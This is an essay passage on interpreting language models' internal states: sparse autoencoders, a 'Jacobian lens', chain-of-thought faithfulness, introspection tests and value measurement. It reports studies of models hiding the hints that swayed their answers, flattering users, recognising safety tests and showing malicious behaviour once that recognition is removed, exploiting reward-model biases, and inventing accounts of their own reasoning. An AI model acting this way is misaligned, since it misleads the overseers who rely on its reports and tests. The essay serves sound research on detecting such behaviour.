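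Sparse autoencoders are better at finding the unexpected. These are small networks that learn to re-create a model's activity while using very few of their units at once. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues trained one with 34 million units on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and only about 100 units were active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed to make sense, though Claude made that judgement. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively. Just over half of London's boroughs had their own units.

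A list of such units is mostly a list of concepts, and some units may not represent concepts at all. One unit was active when Claude was being sycophantic, but people can flatter someone without thinking about flattery. Chalmers suggests combining these units with probes like Feng's to see which concepts belong together in one claim. This would still not show whether the system believes the claim or wants it to be true.

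### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic published a new method for reading a model's internal activity. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activity that makes a model ready to say a word, whether or not it ever says it. They call their tool the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ it uses the average

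J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ]

Here h_ℓ is the list of numbers that the model holds at that layer for one position in the text, and h_final is the corresponding list at the last layer, for the same position or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in h_ℓ would change h_final. The researchers averaged it over a thousand passages to find a general tendency to say something rather than an effect specific to one passage. When the activity at a given moment is multiplied by J_ℓ and the result is converted into words as in the model's last step, the output is a ranked list of the words that the activity makes the model more likely to say.

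The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache describe several of the experiments in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the lens showed 9 and then 7. The researchers also had Claude read a passage in Spanish and swapped its representation of "Spanish" for "French". Claude answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and "the franc" when asked what currency was used before the euro. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

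This experiment comes closer to finding a belief than most. One change altered several answers, each as one would expect from someone who thought the passage was French. The experiment also shows how limited the belief was, since the model's ordinary writing didn't depend on it. Anthropic reports that when researchers kept Claude from using such representations, it still talked normally but "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". Gurnee and colleagues are more cautious, saying that the model struggled with more complex reasoning.

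Other findings are harder to interpret. When Claude read made-up search results, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fraud", which Claude did not necessarily write. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". The model may have intended to trick someone, but the same words could appear if it had merely noticed that the code would do so. Chalmers's question about "clock" and "cheap" applies here too. The researchers could try to answer it by removing the representation and checking whether the model stopped writing the code or only lost the ability to describe it.

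Gurnee and colleagues call the lens approximate and incomplete. Unless researchers extend it, it finds only concepts that the model can express in a single unit of its vocabulary, usually a word or part of one. It gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The researchers worked for the company that makes the model and invited the commentaries themselves, but one commentator, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings on a model whose weights are public.

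### Reasoning on the page

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Chalmers calls this reasoning "pre-interpreted" because it is already in sentences, which often state goals and probabilities. It also helps produce the answer, since what the model has written affects what it writes next. In the best case, it could serve as a thought log.

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer by changing something that affects the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions. In some prompts, the right answer in the worked examples was always (A). In others, the user suggested a wrong answer. Across thirteen kinds of task, these changes lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. The models wrote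 plausible arguments for the wrong answers and systematically failed to mention the changes that had influenced them.

Both of those models are long out of date, and neither had the later training that makes models reason at length. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested two models with this training. Each question was asked with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the models weren't omitting it to be brief.

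The results resemble those of the stocking experiment, in which shoppers explained their choices without mentioning the position of the stockings. But Nisbett and Wilson could compare only groups of shoppers, while Chen and colleagues could ask the same model the same question with and without the hint. This gave them much better evidence of what had changed a particular answer, though some changes could have been due to chance.

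An omitted hint doesn't show that everything else in the reasoning is false. A model might take the professor's word and also do the sum. A model can probably also leave out a hint more easily than a step in a long calculation, because if it can't do the whole calculation at once, it needs the earlier steps written out. Chalmers adds that written reasoning is likely to leave out many of a system's attitudes, and that it reveals little about a system that doesn't use it to reach its answers.

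### Reports checked against planted thoughts

A model can also describe its own states when asked, and researchers can check such a report by putting the model in a known state. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the activity that went with a concept, such as writing in capital letters, and added it to Claude's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models at this, noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. It almost never claimed to notice an injection when there was none. Sometimes it reported a real injection before writing anything connected with the concept, so in those cases it can't have worked out the answer by reading its own words.

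In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Claude's answer and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually said it was an accident. But if he had also planted the concept of bread in its earlier activity, Claude often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for it. This looks much like the card trick with the photographs. The difference between the two cases is evidence that Claude consulted some trace of its earlier states rather than only the text.

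A model's reports of how it did something seem less reliable than its reports of what it had in mind. In another study from 2025, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, as schoolchildren learn to. Dehaene and Naccache compare this with the fictitious explanations people give of their own behaviour.

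These results support the claim that some of a model's reports depend on the state they describe. But the success rate is only one in five, so a model's failure to notice a thought is almost no evidence that the thought was absent.

### What a model values

The simplest way to study a model's values is to give it a questionnaire. Röttger and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that models answered political questions differently when they could write freely than when they had to pick from set options. Their answers also changed with the wording of the instructions. Gadamer's complaint about slanted questions applies here, and a model has no life outside the questionnaire that a researcher could use to decide which answer to believe.

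Choices might be a better guide. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had models choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that larger models' choices fitted a single ranking better. This is evidence of consistency, but the outcomes were hypothetical and the models lost nothing by choosing either, so the test was more like a questionnaire than an auction. Real choices would still need interpreting. Chalmers says that, roughly, a system wants an outcome when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. If the bidding program stops at £600, it may care about profit and think a dealer would pay that much, or it may be following its client's limit.

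A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional" during safety tests, and that removing these representations could bring out malicious behaviour the model had not shown before. The obvious explanation is that the model had behaved well because it took the situation for a test. But removing the representations might also have disturbed something else, so researchers would want to check whether more realistic tests produce the same change.

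Internal measures of a model's values are at an early stage. Chalmers thinks it isn't obvious that any current method detects goals. Gurnee and colleagues had some success with a model that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of the programs used to score its answers. The lens showed "reward" and "bias". They knew about this flaw in advance, so the case is useful for calibrating the lens, but nobody knows the right answer in advance for a model whose values emerged unplanned.

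In their most interesting experiment on values, they trained a model to state certain ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, though they had not trained the behaviour itself. When they removed the representations that the training had put in place, most of the improvement disappeared. So in this case, what the model was ready to say about its conduct and what guided that conduct had a common source. This doesn't settle whether the principles had become its values, because a person who behaves honestly only while he remembers a sermon doesn't yet value honesty very much.

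### Language without a shared world

Writers in the tradition of Gadamer doubt that a model means anything by "honest" or "clock". In *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, Razeghi (2026) reports Pinell's argument that language models have not acquired natural language, because they lack what comes with it: a grounding in the world, genuine understanding, a community of discourse and a historical tradition. For Gadamer, people share a world through a language that others have handed down to them, rather than first having a world and then attaching words to it. A program that only continues text does not share a world in this way.

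Durt's *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* makes the argument more precise by distinguishing a word's co-text, the text around it, from its full context, which includes what people are doing when they use it. Someone who has never seen a shehnai can learn from a dictionary that it resembles an Indian oboe, but only because she already knows what some of those words refer to and has perhaps been to a concert. Durt says that a model has only the co-text, but he accepts that this makes up for the missing context remarkably well, because people wrote the text while living in the world it describes.

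The other side can use that concession. Burge's patient could think about arthritis by relying on people who knew more. A model might get the content of "arthritis" in much the same way from the people who wrote its training texts, and Chalmers thinks models arguably inherit the meanings of the language they use. Durt could reply that the patient had sore wrists and a doctor to ask, and that he relied on others by deferring to them, which takes more than having copied their habits. This reply is plausible for now, but it is weaker against a model that works with cameras or tools and accepts corrections from the people it deals with.

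Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that asserting something means taking on a commitment. Others may challenge it, and the speaker bears the consequences if it fails. In an exchange with a model, he argues, only the human judges what is correct and answers for it. He accepts Lindsey's findings but says they make no difference, because a system could report its states reliably without being answerable for what it reports. He says no test of ability could change this, because being answerable depends on the system's position among people. If he is right, a bidding program can't strictly make an offer, though its client can use it to make one.

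Fenoglio's argument seems right about offers and promises. It is less convincing about reasoning, because a dog that nobody holds to account may still work out which tree the cat ran up. If a program bids £400, the seller may need to know who is liable, but an engineer who asks why it bid that much is asking about its computation, and the argument is no reason for her not to ask.

Hermeneutic writers have more to offer on how people should use and test models. Razeghi reserves understanding for people and treats a model's output as a candidate reading. He worries that readers will take a fluent summary of a judgment or a scripture as its settled meaning, without seeing the passages it relies on or the readings it left out. He also reports an argument from a related paper on alignment that general principles don't determine how they should be applied. Suppose the client tells his program to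 be honest, and the seller asks it for the highest price the client would pay. Nobody can tell from the word "honest" whether the program may decline to answer. An engineer who found "honest" active inside the program would still have to find out which interpretation of honesty it was acting on.

Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Hermeneutics*, go further than Razeghi and say that models themselves "do" interpretation, though not as people do. They point out that a model adjusts its representation of each word in light of the whole passage, and the passage in light of its words, and they call this the hermeneutic circle. The likeness is real, but Dilthey's reader also asks whether her reading of the whole is what the author meant. The paper's advice on testing doesn't depend on the comparison. Standard tests assume one right answer, but a condolence letter that suits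 one family can seem cold to another. The paper recommends that researchers repeat and revise their tests, involve people as well as machines, and account for the setting where people use the output.

### From outside or from inside

Some philosophers think interpretation from outside is enough. Davidson's interpreter had only behaviour as evidence. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people may treat a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so predicts what it will do. Bubeck and colleagues took a similar approach to GPT-4 in 2023. They adapted tests that psychologists use on people and concluded that the model showed "sparks" of general intelligence.

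Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, objects that such tests rely on background knowledge. When a child points to where someone will look for a hidden biscuit, psychologists credit her with reasoning partly because they know her brain is much like an adult's. They can't assume that similarity in a model trained on much of the internet. Grzankowski recalls Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof but was responding to people's unintended cues. He concludes that it matters how a system produces its answers, and that researchers should look inside the system.

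Clever Hans supports the other side better than Grzankowski allows. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst exposed the horse by studying only its behaviour. He had people ask questions they didn't know the answers to, and Hans failed. Careful behavioural experiments can therefore do a good deal to separate mechanisms that look alike. They work less well when a system may have seen the test before or may recognise it as a test, both real possibilities with a language model. Looking inside helps there, but Grzankowski's argument doesn't show that it settles everything. If content depends partly on surroundings, as Putnam and Burge argued, looking inside a system isn't enough to determine its content.

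### What full access changes

Complete access to a model's workings helps most in finding out which reason it acted on. Suppose the client has told his program both that the clock was his grandmother's and that he would hate to lose it to the man in the green coat. Either could explain why it bid £700. Weber thought that a historian studying a person could only imagine removing one motive and guess what would have happened. The engineers can copy the program as it stood just before the bid, remove its representation of the rival from one copy and of the grandmother from another, and see which copy stops bidding. They can repeat this a thousand times. If only the copy without the rival stops, they have very good evidence that the program bid because of him, provided they removed exactly what they meant to.

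The access does not help the engineers meet that condition. To know that a pattern stands for the rival, they need examples that somebody has already interpreted, just as neuroscientists do to calibrate a decoder. They also could not tell from the numbers whether the program was bidding on the grandmother's clock or on a perfect copy, just as nobody could tell this about the client from a scan.
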